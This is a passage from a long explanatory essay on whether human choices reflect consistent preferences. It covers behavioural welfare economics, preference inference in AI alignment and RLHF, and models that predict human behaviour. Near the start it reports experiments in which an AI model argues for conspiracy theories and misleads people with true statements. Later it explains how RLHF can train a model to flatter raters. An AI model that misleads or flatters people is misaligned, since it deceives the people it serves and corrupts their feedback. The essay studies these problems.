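| Standard | −12.9 points | +11.9 points | 89 / 77 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | −11.2 points | +4.8 points | 91 / 90 |

In the first two versions, the case for a conspiracy theory was as effective as the case against it. People who heard the case for it even rated the arguments as stronger. This casts doubt on the view that listeners can reliably tell a good argument from a bad one.

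The third version gives more reason for hope. Some of the difference arose because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, often because it started out in favour but switched to arguing against it as it set out the facts. But the case for the theory was still less persuasive than the case against it after the researchers allowed for this. Since the claims on both sides were now about equally accurate, people seem to have noticed, to some extent, how well the facts supported the conclusion.

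People didn't reliably notice when the model was misleading them. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, it increased belief by between 8 and 13 points, depending on the version. A speaker can mislead people with true statements, which Costello, Pelrine and colleagues call paltering. For example, the American flag really does move in film from the Moon, and a viewer may think this shows there was wind unless she knows that the astronauts were twisting the pole and that in a vacuum no air slows the cloth down. When another AI conversation corrected what people had heard, their belief fell below where it had started, so they did respond to the missing facts once they had them.

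In all these comparisons, the sound and unsound arguments were for opposite conclusions, and people may find some conclusions easier to accept whatever the argument. A decisive experiment would give people two arguments for the *same* conclusion, equal in length, tone and number of true facts. The facts would support the conclusion in one argument and be as irrelevant as the moving flag in the other. Specialists would have to judge beforehand which was which, without knowing how persuasive either was, to avoid the circularity in the exam study.

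If the sound argument and the unsound one both moved people by 12 points, that would show that people respond to how an argument looks, and the conspiracy experiments would lose much of their value as evidence for the rationalist model. If the sound argument moved them by 12 points and the unsound one by 3, people would be responding to reasons, however quickly or emotionally they reached their beliefs. The experiment would be worth running twice, once with people reading alone and once with time to look things up and argue back. Mercier and Sperber's theory implies that listeners are good at finding flaws in other people's arguments, but they can't find a flaw that depends on a fact they have never heard.

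## Is there a consistent set of preferences under the biases?

A person who thinks a moving flag proves that the Moon landing was faked has made a factual mistake that someone better informed can correct. It is harder to say what mistake a person has made if he takes cake because it was at the front of the counter. Many economists treat such a choice as a consistent preference plus an error, and try to recover the preference by removing the error. Research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people want, often relies on the same idea, because a system that learns from people's behaviour has to separate their wishes from their mistakes.

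### Whichever dish comes first

The lawyer Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler described the best-known example in 2003. Customers in a cafeteria tend to choose whatever is most prominent on the counter. Suppose one customer, Joe, takes cake when cake comes first and fruit when fruit comes first. The cafeteria's director has to put something first, and Joe's choice depends on her arrangement, so there is nothing he would choose without her influence. Sunstein and Thaler concluded that she should pick the arrangement she thinks will make her customers best off.

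In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein said the aim was to make people "better off, as judged by themselves", so the cafeteria director should not impose her own tastes. To find out how a customer like Joe judges, she has to work out what he would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) find the same approach throughout behavioural welfare economics, which studies how to measure people's well-being when their choices are inconsistent. The approach is called preference purification, and purified preferences are those a person would supposedly show without errors of reasoning.

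Sometimes the preference beneath a mistake is easy to identify. In some energy markets, competing companies sell exactly the same product, but their tariffs are so complicated that many customers fail to pick the cheapest. We can safely assume that these customers would rather pay less.

A coffee mug is a harder case. In an experiment that Kahneman, Thaler and Jack Knetsch published in 1990, students who could choose between a mug and a sum of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Others were given the mug first and wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it back, although both groups could leave with either a mug or money. The usual explanation is that people feel a loss more strongly than a gain. An economist who regards the extra weight on losses as an error can divide the sellers' figure by about 2.3 and report a true value of $3.12. Another could suppose that people don't appreciate a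 mug until they own it, multiply the choosers' figure by about 2.3 and report $7.12. Both corrections remove the inconsistency, and the prices give no reason to prefer either one.

### A rational agent inside a shell

Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats a person as an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences that don't change with how the food is displayed, but the shell, which includes limited attention and weak self-control, stops it from acting on them. No economist claims that people are literally built this way. But the method works only if Joe could reason his way to a preference between cake and fruit that stays the same wherever the cake is, and nothing in psychology shows that correct reasoning would give him one.

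If deliberation evolved later than intuition and mainly helps when intuition runs into difficulty, we have no reason to expect it to produce a complete set of preferences on its own. It may therefore not be the inner agent, even though it seems an obvious candidate.

Infante and colleagues imagine a man with Joe's tastes and feelings but with Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how each dish would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. He would ignore the display if these facts settled which dish was better for him, but the theory of rational choice contains no formula for weighing enjoyment against health. If his reasons don't settle the choice, he will still feel drawn to the dish at the front, and it is hard to see what mistake he makes by taking it. He could avoid inconsistency by deciding arbitrarily that fruit is better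 and sticking to that. But he would have invented this preference, so the director could not have found it in Joe.

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory, had to resolve a conflict in his own preferences. It concerned four gambles, which he pictured as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
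| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Like many people, Savage preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, but gamble 4 to gamble 3. If U($0) is 0, expected utility theory gives

EU(1) − EU(2) = EU(3) − EU(4) = 0.11 × U($500,000) − 0.10 × U($2,500,000)

so anyone who prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 should also prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4. Savage asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He decided that he wouldn't, switched to gamble 3, and said that he had corrected an error.

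Infante and colleagues reply that Savage had only used another intuition to reject one of the others. Someone who reflected differently might have kept the preference for gamble 4 and given up the one for gamble 1, which would have been just as consistent. Savage's reflection gave him consistent preferences, but it doesn't show he had them all along.

### Joe at the mirror

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had defended purification in a 2012 book, agreed that nobody has an inner rational agent but denied that purification needs one. He thought we could work out Joe's purified preference from ordinary facts about him. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, then health and appearance matter more to him than sweets, so his purified preference is for fruit. Hausman also regards preferences as evidence of what is good for a person,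 not as what makes it good, so he can accept that the evidence is sometimes unclear.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answered by adding to the story. Their Joe cares about his health, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that a person can be too strict with himself. In the cafeteria, when he is hungry, he decides the cake is worth having. Later, looking at his waistline in the mirror, he regrets it. But if he had brought too little money to buy the cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Hausman can call the cake a mistake only if he gives Joe's judgement at the mirror priority over his judgement in the cafeteria. If we ask Joe which judgement reflects his true self, his answer may depend on where he is at the time.

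Hausman also suggested experiments that present the options without bias. This is difficult because people sometimes choose one option over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected, and neither choosing nor pricing is obviously the biased method.

Hausman's reply works for some people. If a man regrets his binges whether he is hungry or full, and keeps cake out of his house, the evidence from several situations agrees. But it is not a general method, because the evidence conflicts in the case of the more complicated Joe. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) defends the idea that people are better off when they get what they would want if well informed, and addresses the inner rational agent among other objections.

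### Coherence as a standard

Purification also need not assume anything about how Joe's mind works. A later defence of it uses coherence as a standard for assessing Joe from outside, much as Icard uses resource rationality. On this account, Joe's purified preferences are the ones he would have if his beliefs, aims and preferences were made coherent with as little change as possible. An economist could remove the contradictions from Joe's preferences without supposing that part of Joe already holds the result, just as an editor can correct contradictions in a manuscript without supposing that the author has a perfect version in his head.

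This is a good answer to the psychological objection, but there is often more than one way to remove a contradiction. Suppose Joe aims to stay healthy, believes that this requires taking the fruit, and intends to take the cake. He could become coherent with a single change, by giving up either the cake or the aim of staying healthy. Giving up on his health would probably conflict with other things he wants, such as living to see his grandchildren grow up, which favours the fruit. If such considerations don't settle the choice, an economist can sensibly add that health is generally good for people, but she is then relying on something other than Joe's own preferences.

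### Four axioms

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, a paper with the subtitle "an impossibility result", sets out four axioms that economists use to infer what is good for people from their choices. In plain words, they are roughly these:

- Normative individualism: what is better for a person depends on her own choices. An option can be better for her only if she would choose it in at least one context, and it must be better if she would choose it in every context.
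- Behavioural context-independence: she makes the same choice in every context.
- Normative context-independence: the same option is better for her in every context.
- Consumer sovereignty: whatever she chooses in a context is better for her in that context.

The axioms are compatible if a person's choices never vary with the context. But Joe chooses cake when the cake comes first and fruit when the fruit comes first. Consumer sovereignty then implies that the dish he chooses in each context is better for him in that context, whereas normative context-independence implies that the same dish is better in both. An economist has to give up one of these two axioms. Normative individualism doesn't determine which one, because Joe chooses each dish in some context.

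Purification keeps the axiom of normative context-independence. The paper argues that this axiom has only limited justification when people's choices depend on context, and concludes that a general strategy for finding true preferences "might be impossible". That caution is appropriate, because although the conflict shows that economists can't keep all the axioms, they may still be able to learn what a particular person wants from other evidence.

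Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, recommend that economists state which of these values they rely on. They also propose a weaker form of consumer sovereignty, in which a choice settles what is better for a person only if she knows what is influencing her. By that standard, the director should first tell Joe about the effect of the display.

### One lunch, several explanations

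Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a parallel result about AI systems that try to work out what people want by watching them. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores how good each possible action is. The planner turns those scores into behaviour, so it includes all the person's biases. The system observes only the behaviour and has to infer both components.

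Suppose the cake is at the front today and Joe takes it. The table gives four explanations.

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | How Joe chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the dish with the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the dish with the lower reward |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | Takes the front dish, whatever the rewards |
| Distracted fruit lover | 0 | 1 | Takes the front dish because it catches his eye |

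Watching Joe on other days doesn't help us choose between these explanations. If he takes the fruit when it is at the front, the habit and the distraction explain that too. The rational explanation still fits if the reward goes to whichever dish is at the front, and the anti-rational one fits with the signs reversed. The cafeteria director may favour the last explanation, but a distracted cake lover would behave in the same way.

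Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward is. They assume the system already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more data would not solve the problem.

The mistake could be serious. Suppose the dish Joe wants is worth 1 to him and the other is worth −1. A system that always buys him cake loses 2 points if he wants fruit. A system that tosses a coin loses 1 point on average, whichever he wants. That is half the worst possible loss, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general proof that a system with no information about the reward can't guarantee a smaller one.

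Scientists often use Occam's razor to choose between theories that fit the data equally well, preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By that measure, the anti-rational Joe is about as simple as the rational Joe, although he seems contrived. The program only has to reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner reverse it back.

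The explanation from habit is even simpler, because it contains little beyond the information needed to reproduce Joe's behaviour, which any adequate explanation must include. A realistic explanation also has to specify his biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's errors would include many details like this, so it would probably be longer than a description of what the person does.

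Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but don't prove it. Their result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one that expressed the realistic explanation in a single symbol. Still, it is hard to see why the true explanation of a person's behaviour should be the shortest.

### Breaking the tie

To choose between the explanations, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. These could include the following:

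- People get what they want more often than chance would allow. This rules out the anti-rational Joe.
- People usually want something from their lunch. This rules out the explanation from habit, in which Joe has no preferences at all.
- Nobody cares for its own sake where on the counter a dish is. This rules out a rational Joe who simply wants whatever is at the front.
- What people say they want, when they are calm and well informed, is a good guide to what they do want. This could separate the distracted fruit lover from the distracted cake lover.

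Most people would readily accept the first three assumptions. The assumption about calm, informed statements is much more controversial because it gives authority to Joe at the mirror. Asking Joe doesn't avoid the problem, because his answer is also behaviour, and we can infer his preferences from it only if we assume something about why people say what they say.

People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree, so they must share many of the assumptions behind these judgements, though not all. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a problem like Savage's. Anyone who corrects for bias in the feedback people give an AI model has to make such assumptions too.

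It may also help to know how a person reaches a decision. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but he is betting as though his is stronger. She matches his bet, so they show their cards and the winner takes the money. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is in love with Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has inferred from his confidence that he will. Her action is the same in both cases, even though her goals are opposite. If we could read the procedure in her head, we could see whether she was relying on the cards or on Bob's manner, and whether she was trying to win or lose.

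This would be better evidence than her bet alone, but we would still have to know what the parts of the procedure represented. Nothing in a brain is labelled "chance of winning", as a variable in a program might be.

### Preferences made on the spot

Purification and the rational explanation both assume that Joe had a preference between cake and fruit before he reached the counter. Perhaps he cared about his health and about enjoying his lunch, but formed that preference only when he had to choose. On this view, people construct preferences from their values and whatever reasons come to mind at the time.

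An article on a London School of Economics blog defends part of this idea. It points out that desires for things like health and tastiness are vague, and that there may be no single correct way to combine them, so Joe may strike a slightly different balance each time, and each balance may be permissible. The article concludes that we should not treat inconsistent choices as mistakes unless we have a specific reason to, such as a false belief.

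Walasek and Brown (2023) go further and deny that people have a universal scale of value. They suggest that people can compare options only with respect to a particular value, which may depend on their current goal or state. Joe might compare cake and fruit as treats when he is hungry, and by their effect on his health when he is looking in the mirror. Without a common scale, a person faces much the same difficulty as a committee whose members rank the options differently. The woman who compared three flats by rent, size and location had this difficulty, and her preferences formed a circle.

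Constructed preferences need not be arbitrary. Joe's values may leave the choice between cake and fruit open but rule out a mouldy cake. The customers who overpaid for energy can still be making a mistake, because the other tariff is cheaper and no worse in any other way. So on this view, some inconsistent choices are still mistakes, but consistency alone can't identify the right choice.

It also allows for some of what economists do. A doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. Infante and colleagues accept that she may need to make the answers consistent before she can use them. They compare her to an economist who has to give everyone in a model a single home address, although some people have two homes and others have none. The adjusted answers are useful as long as nobody treats the adjustment as a discovery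 about the patient. An AI system that made decisions for people could do the same, or it could try to learn their values instead of their preferences.

### How to find out

If consistent preferences lie under people's biases, different ways of removing the biases should lead a person to the same answer. Suppose researchers randomly assign people to see either cake or fruit first, and 70% of those who see cake first choose cake, but only 30% of those who see fruit first do. The researchers then show everyone both displays, give them the facts about each dish, and let them think for as long as they like.

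If people had latent preferences that the display was obscuring, about the same proportion of each group should end up choosing cake, perhaps 45%. Individuals should also give the same answer if they repeat the experiment months later from the opposite starting point. But if people construct their preferences, everyone might become perfectly consistent while the gap between the groups remained, because what they saw first influenced what they constructed.

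Most people answered the disease problem consistently when Stanovich and West showed them both versions, one describing lives saved and the other deaths. This consistency is evidence of latent preferences only if people who read about lives saved first settled on the same programme as people who read about deaths first. Otherwise, they may just have stuck to their first answer to avoid contradicting themselves.

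Latent preferences should also predict what people do in new settings. If Joe's purified preference is for fruit, he should tend to buy fruit when he orders groceries at home, where no food is displayed at the front of a counter. A model that included this preference should predict his orders better than one that included only his mood, his hunger and what was on his screen.

Existing evidence is not very encouraging for latent preferences in cases like Joe's. In a 1998 field experiment, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen let workers choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most workers would have been hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, whatever the time of delivery. The time of choosing affected their choices even though the food was a week away. But nobody asked these workers to compare their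 choices and reconsider, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have settled on.

Even if reflection led people to the same answers from every starting point, an observer would still have to assume that it brought them closer to what they wanted. A thoroughly anti-rational Joe would also settle on an answer, but it would be the dish he liked least.

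## What AI systems assume about the people they learn from

The designers of most AI systems that learn from people's choices assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) finds this assumption in several of the main methods for aligning AI. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers a person's reward function from what she does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model. Engineers estimate a reward function from these comparisons, then train the model to write answers that score highly on it. Designers of recommender systems make a similar assumption when they treat whatever a user clicks on as what she finds most rewarding.

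### One number for human error

The usual formula is the Boltzmann-rational model. When a person compares answers A and B,

P(A over B) = logistic( β × (r(A) − r(B)) )

where r is the reward of each answer and logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. β sets how reliably the person picks the better answer. If β is 0, she might as well toss a coin, and as β grows she gets closer to choosing the better answer every time. With β = 1 and a difference in reward of 2, she chooses it 88% of the time.

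Tan and colleagues list several justifications for the formula. One is that it adds as little as possible to what an observer already knows about a person's behaviour. Another is that it can describe someone who must spend energy to find the best option, which makes it a simple relative of resource rationality.

The formula still assumes that people choose consistently, apart from random errors, but it doesn't require them to reason consciously. In RLHF, engineers usually fit one reward function to everyone's comparisons, so they treat all the raters as one person who sometimes makes errors.

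Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one. The difference in reward that best fits these ratings is ln(70/30) / β.

| Assumed β | Flattery's lead in reward |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 1.69 |
| 0.1 | 8.47 |

Flattery scores higher whatever β is. An engineer who distrusts the raters and lowers β makes the lead even bigger, because if people are almost guessing, only a huge difference in quality could split them 70 to 30. A fixed β can therefore rescale the raters' error but never reverse it. Asking 10,000 people instead of 100 wouldn't help either if 7,000 of them preferred flattery.

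This happens because the formula treats mistakes as noise. Noise can shrink the majority for the better answer, but it can't make most people choose the worse one, the way a bias does in the Linda problem. A system trained on the answers of Tversky and Kahneman's undergraduates would learn, at any fixed β, that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, reaches a related conclusion from information theory. He treats a person's judgement as a channel that can carry only so much information about what she wants. Suppose it takes 10 bits to identify what she wants from 1,024 equally likely possibilities, but her feedback carries only 4 bits. By Cao's formula, a system trying to pick the right possibility will be wrong at least 1 − (4 + 1)/10 = 50% of the time, and more data of the same kind won't lower that minimum. The result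 is purely theoretical and assumes that the amount her feedback can reveal is fixed, though better questions might reveal more.

### Marking some ratings as biased

The result can change if β differs from one rating to another. Suppose a judge decides that the 70 raters who chose flattery were biased, and gives their ratings a β of 0.1, while the other 30 keep a β of 1. If x is the accurate answer's lead, the best fit is the x that maximises

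70 × ln logistic(−0.1x) + 30 × ln logistic(x)

which is about 1.9, so the accurate answer now wins. It would win with any β below about 0.43 for the 70. But if the judge had decided that the other 30 were biased, perhaps against friendly answers, and given *them* a β of 0.1, flattery would lead by about 3.7. The ratings are the same in both cases. The accurate answer wins only because the judge already held that accuracy matters more than flattery, which is the sort of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem says an observer needs.

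Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model as the judge. It estimates the probability D that a bias influenced a particular choice, and the rating's β is then

β = logistic( k × (θ − D) )

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. If k is 10 and θ is 0.5, for example, a choice that the judge considers 90% likely to be biased gets a β of 0.02, and one it considers 10% likely gets 0.98.

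The judge assesses both the question and the answer a person chose. A rater with statistical training may avoid the trap in the Linda problem, and her rating is especially useful because so many others fall into it. If the system gave every rating of a tricky question a low β, it would discount hers too. However, a β that depends on the answer is no longer really a model of how people choose. In the flattery example, the probabilities of choosing each answer would add up to 1.32 instead of 1. This β is better understood as a weight on each rating.

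Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to trigger biases. One has 205 questions covering eight biases, including anchoring and the conjunction fallacy. The other, called CogBias, has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. For each question, they paired the correct or least biased answer with a biased one. They simulated biased raters, rather than using human ones, by marking the biased answer as the preferred one in, for instance, three ratings out of four. They then trained a small language model on these ratings and tested it on new questions. The table gives the percentage of its answers on CogBias that were correct or least biased. Before training, the model scored 42.4%.

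| Share of training ratings that favoured the biased answer | Fixed β of 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased ratings out of four, every fixed β tested, from 0.1 to 1, produced a model that almost always gave the biased answer, as the flattery example suggests. A random β for each question did no better. On the smaller set, the judge's β raised accuracy to 49%, compared with 9% to 10% for the fixed values. It also beat the untrained model by 8 points, but with only 21 test questions, that difference could be chance.

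The improvement depended heavily on how well the judge recognised each bias. Accuracy was over 80 points higher than with a fixed β for the 21 biases it recognised more than 85% of the time, but at most one point higher for four biases it could barely detect. To help the judge, the researchers gave it 20 labelled examples of each bias in CogBias and reversed its scores for any bias where they tended to point the wrong way. They also chose k and θ using questions whose answers they knew.

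So the experiment shows that a system can ignore bad ratings if another source can identify them. It doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. If the judge can recognise the better answer, engineers could train the model on the judge's assessments alone, but Horter and colleagues' main comparisons don't include that. Real raters would be a harder test, because they make mistakes that no psychologist has named and may have good reasons for choices that look biased.

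Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences which their biases sometimes hide. They admit it is risky to let a language model overrule what people say, but reply that they do so only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That is a good answer for the Linda problem, where the correct answer follows from logic. It is much weaker for the coffee mugs, where the experiment showed that the prices were inconsistent but not which price was the mistake. Flattery is in between. A rater may overlook an error because the answer praised her, or she may be having a bad week and really want encouragement.

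### Earlier attempts to learn people's biases

Researchers had tried for about a decade to account for bias when inferring what people want. In 2016, Owain Evans and colleagues took the obvious approach of writing known biases into the model of the person. Tan and colleagues point out that this approach is only as good as psychologists' current list of biases. If the list omits an important bias, the system will mistake the effects of that bias for preferences.

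In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to get a system to learn people's biases and preferences together from their behaviour. It often did better when the researchers told it about some known biases. This is what one would expect if behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish people's preferences from their biases.

Other researchers varied β with the kind of feedback, the rater's expertise, or the difficulty of the question, which they estimated from how long people spent on it. These adjustments are useful when some ratings are noisier than others, but a misleading question differs from a hard one because people may answer it quickly, confidently and wrongly.

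Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan reported in 2021 that a system which correctly models a person's irrationality can sometimes learn more from her than it could from a perfectly rational person, because mistakes carry information. Someone who always picks the better of two dishes reveals only which one she prefers. If she instead picks her favorite dish over soup 95% of the time and over salad 60% of the time, her mistakes suggest that she likes salad nearly as much as her favorite. The system can infer this only if it knows how her mistakes arise.

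### People who are still finding out

A woman might keep buying breakfast at the same bakery for four mornings after the baker retires because she is still learning that his successor's bread is bad. An observer who fitted a fixed reward function to her choices that week would wrongly conclude that she liked the bread.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can work out about someone who is still learning what they like. Their example is a service that recommends films to a user who is still discovering which ones she likes. The service has a record of what she watches but not of how much she enjoys it. They prove results for two kinds of learner.

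For one kind of learner, average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. Her regret is the total reward she has lost by not choosing the best option every time. An observer can serve her almost as well as her own choices do by recommending whatever she chose last time, because the regret from these recommendations is at most one unit more than hers. But the observer can't reliably learn how much she likes anything else. Once she watches only thrillers, the observer can't tell from her choices whether she likes comedies almost as much or finds them boring. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any method of inference, there is some learner of this kind about whom the method stays wrong, however long the observer watches her.

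The other kind of learner follows the Boltzmann model. Her estimates of what she likes become accurate, but she never stops making random slips. The observer can recover all her preferences, up to a constant, from how often she chooses each option. If β is 1 and she ends up watching thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, then she values thrillers more than comedies by ln(60/30) = 0.69, and comedies more than documentaries by ln(30/10) = 1.10.

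The observer therefore learns more from the person who keeps making mistakes, but only by relying on a specific theory of those mistakes. The user might watch a comedy three nights in ten because her partner likes them, and the calculation would still give a precise figure for how much *she* likes comedy. In both cases, the proofs also assume that her taste is fixed. If the recommendations help to form her taste, a service that recommends whatever she chose last may itself cause the liking for thrillers that it infers from her choices.

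### Predicting people instead

Another approach drops the assumption of rationality and trains a model to predict what people do. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on the records of 160 psychology experiments, which they had rewritten as text. The records contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people.

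They first tested it on people whose choices they had left out of the training data, and then on experiments that were not in that data at all. They compared it with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. The table shows the typical probability (a geometric mean, calculated from the published scores) that each model gave to the choice a person made.

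| Test | Centaur | Psychologists' models | Original Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 57% | 56% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 54% | 53% |
| Choice between three options | 66% | 38% | 54% |
| Logic questions | 19% | none available | 15% |

Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the familiar experiments. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets, which mainly tests whether Centaur had learned more than the wording. The test with three options was also a fairly small change, because the training data included similar tasks with two options and with more than three. The logic questions differed more from the training data, and Centaur's predictions there were poor, though better than Llama's.

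Binz and colleagues also had Centaur generate choices in a task that separates habit from planning. Some runs relied on habit, some on planning and some on a mixture, much as people do, so Centaur doesn't just imitate an average person. But most of the people in the data came from Western, educated and fairly rich societies. Offers in the ultimatum game vary widely between societies, so Centaur may not predict the choices of the Machiguenga as well as it predicts those of American students.

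### What prediction leaves out

Several critics deny that Centaur shows anything about how people think. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that nobody had tested the model severely and that simple changes to an experiment make it behave implausibly. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports tests in which Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. According to a news report quoted in the blog post *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven.

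Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur understands the experiments, using the four tasks on which it had done best. When they deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models on all four. When they deleted everything except the choices, it still did better on two. They conclude that it relies on superficial patterns, such as how often people repeat their last answer.

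This is good evidence that Centaur can predict people's choices without a description of their task, but weaker evidence that it ignores instructions when it has them, because it did better with the real ones. The order to answer "J" is also a strange test for a model meant to predict people. The participant's earlier choices show that they weren't obeying any such order, so a good predictor should have ignored it.

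Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, praise the dataset but make a more basic objection, that a theory of the mind has to rule some things out. No serious theory allows memories to get easier to recall as time passes, or people to remember long lists better than short ones. A system like Centaur could probably learn to predict people like that just as well if it were given the data, so its success at predicting real people doesn't explain why human memory doesn't work that way.

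Binz and colleagues show one way prediction can help explanation. In an experiment they examined, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts. Another language model suggested that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Centaur predicted the choices much better than this rule. The cases where only Centaur was right showed that people sometimes side with the most reliable expert even when that expert is outvoted. The researchers therefore blended the two parts of the rule, and the new rule predicted the choices as well as Centaur.

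They took this as evidence that people combine heuristics instead of weighing all the ratings. But if the blend averages the scores from the two heuristics, it is also a weighted sum of the ratings, with extra weight on the best expert's. The example does show that researchers can use an opaque model to find where a simple theory fails, but they still have to find a better theory and work out what it means.

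Whether this matters depends on what Centaur is used for. A psychologist who wants to know how many participants an experiment needs can use its predictions without caring how it makes them, as Friedman would have said. But a system that acts on people's behalf needs more than accurate predictions. Even perfect predictions of Joe's choices at the counter wouldn't show which dish to buy him. If the system bought what he would have taken, it would reproduce the counter's effect on him along with his tastes.

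### Expecting too much of people

Most chatbots have had no special training on psychology experiments, but their answers still reflect assumptions about how people behave. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five language models in 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They asked the models which gamble a person would take in 9,831 choices, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10.

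When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting which gambles people would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of taking the gamble that pays more on average. People's actual choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions didn't match either the rule or people's choices very closely. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, it predicted less rational ones, which were closer to what the humans had chosen.

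The word "rational" is too strong here. Expected utility theory doesn't require anyone to take the gamble with the higher average payout, since an extra dollar may be worth less to a person the more she has. Some people who chose the lower average payout may therefore have been consistent. The study shows that the models greatly overestimated how much people care about average winnings.

Liu and colleagues also looked at inferences in the other direction, from choices to preferences. Someone who takes one sweet when she could have had two others instead presumably likes it a lot, but taking the only sweet on offer reveals very little. The researchers had models rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular sweet, and compared the results with rankings people had made in an earlier study. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97, and both were close to the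 ranking that follows from assuming the chooser is rational.

Like the models, people overestimate how rational others are. This makes the models' error hard to notice, because a chatbot that makes the same mistake will seem to understand people quite well. Liu and colleagues recommend training some models to behave as people expect and others to simulate what people do.

These models are now several generations old, and there is less direct evidence about newer ones. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran a large set of classic experiments on several families of language models. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people on tasks about preferences, but the advanced ones often gave rational answers on tasks about beliefs. These experiments tested the models' own choices, though, and a model could choose as people do without accurately predicting what people choose. Priyadarshini's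 *AI models like ChatGPT and Claude overestimate how smart humans really are* describes a newer study that found the same overestimate in strategic situations, where the best move depends on what others will do. Newer models may still have the problem, since in the 2024 tests the more capable models generally kept closer to the rule.

### Acting on the estimate

An error in a system's picture of people does more harm when the system acts on it. In the flattery example, 30 of the 100 raters wanted the accurate answer, but a model that only maximises the estimated reward will flatter all 100. If those 30 had different preferences rather than making mistakes, no choice of β will help them, because the error is in assuming that all the raters share one reward function.

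The value of β also affects how soon a system stops asking questions. Suppose an assistant starts out with no idea whether Joe prefers cake or fruit, and the dish he prefers is worth 1 more to him than the other. The assistant gains 1 point for buying the right lunch and loses 1 for buying the wrong one. Asking him first gets a reliable answer but loses 0.2 points for trying his patience. The assistant should buy without asking only if it is more than 90% sure.

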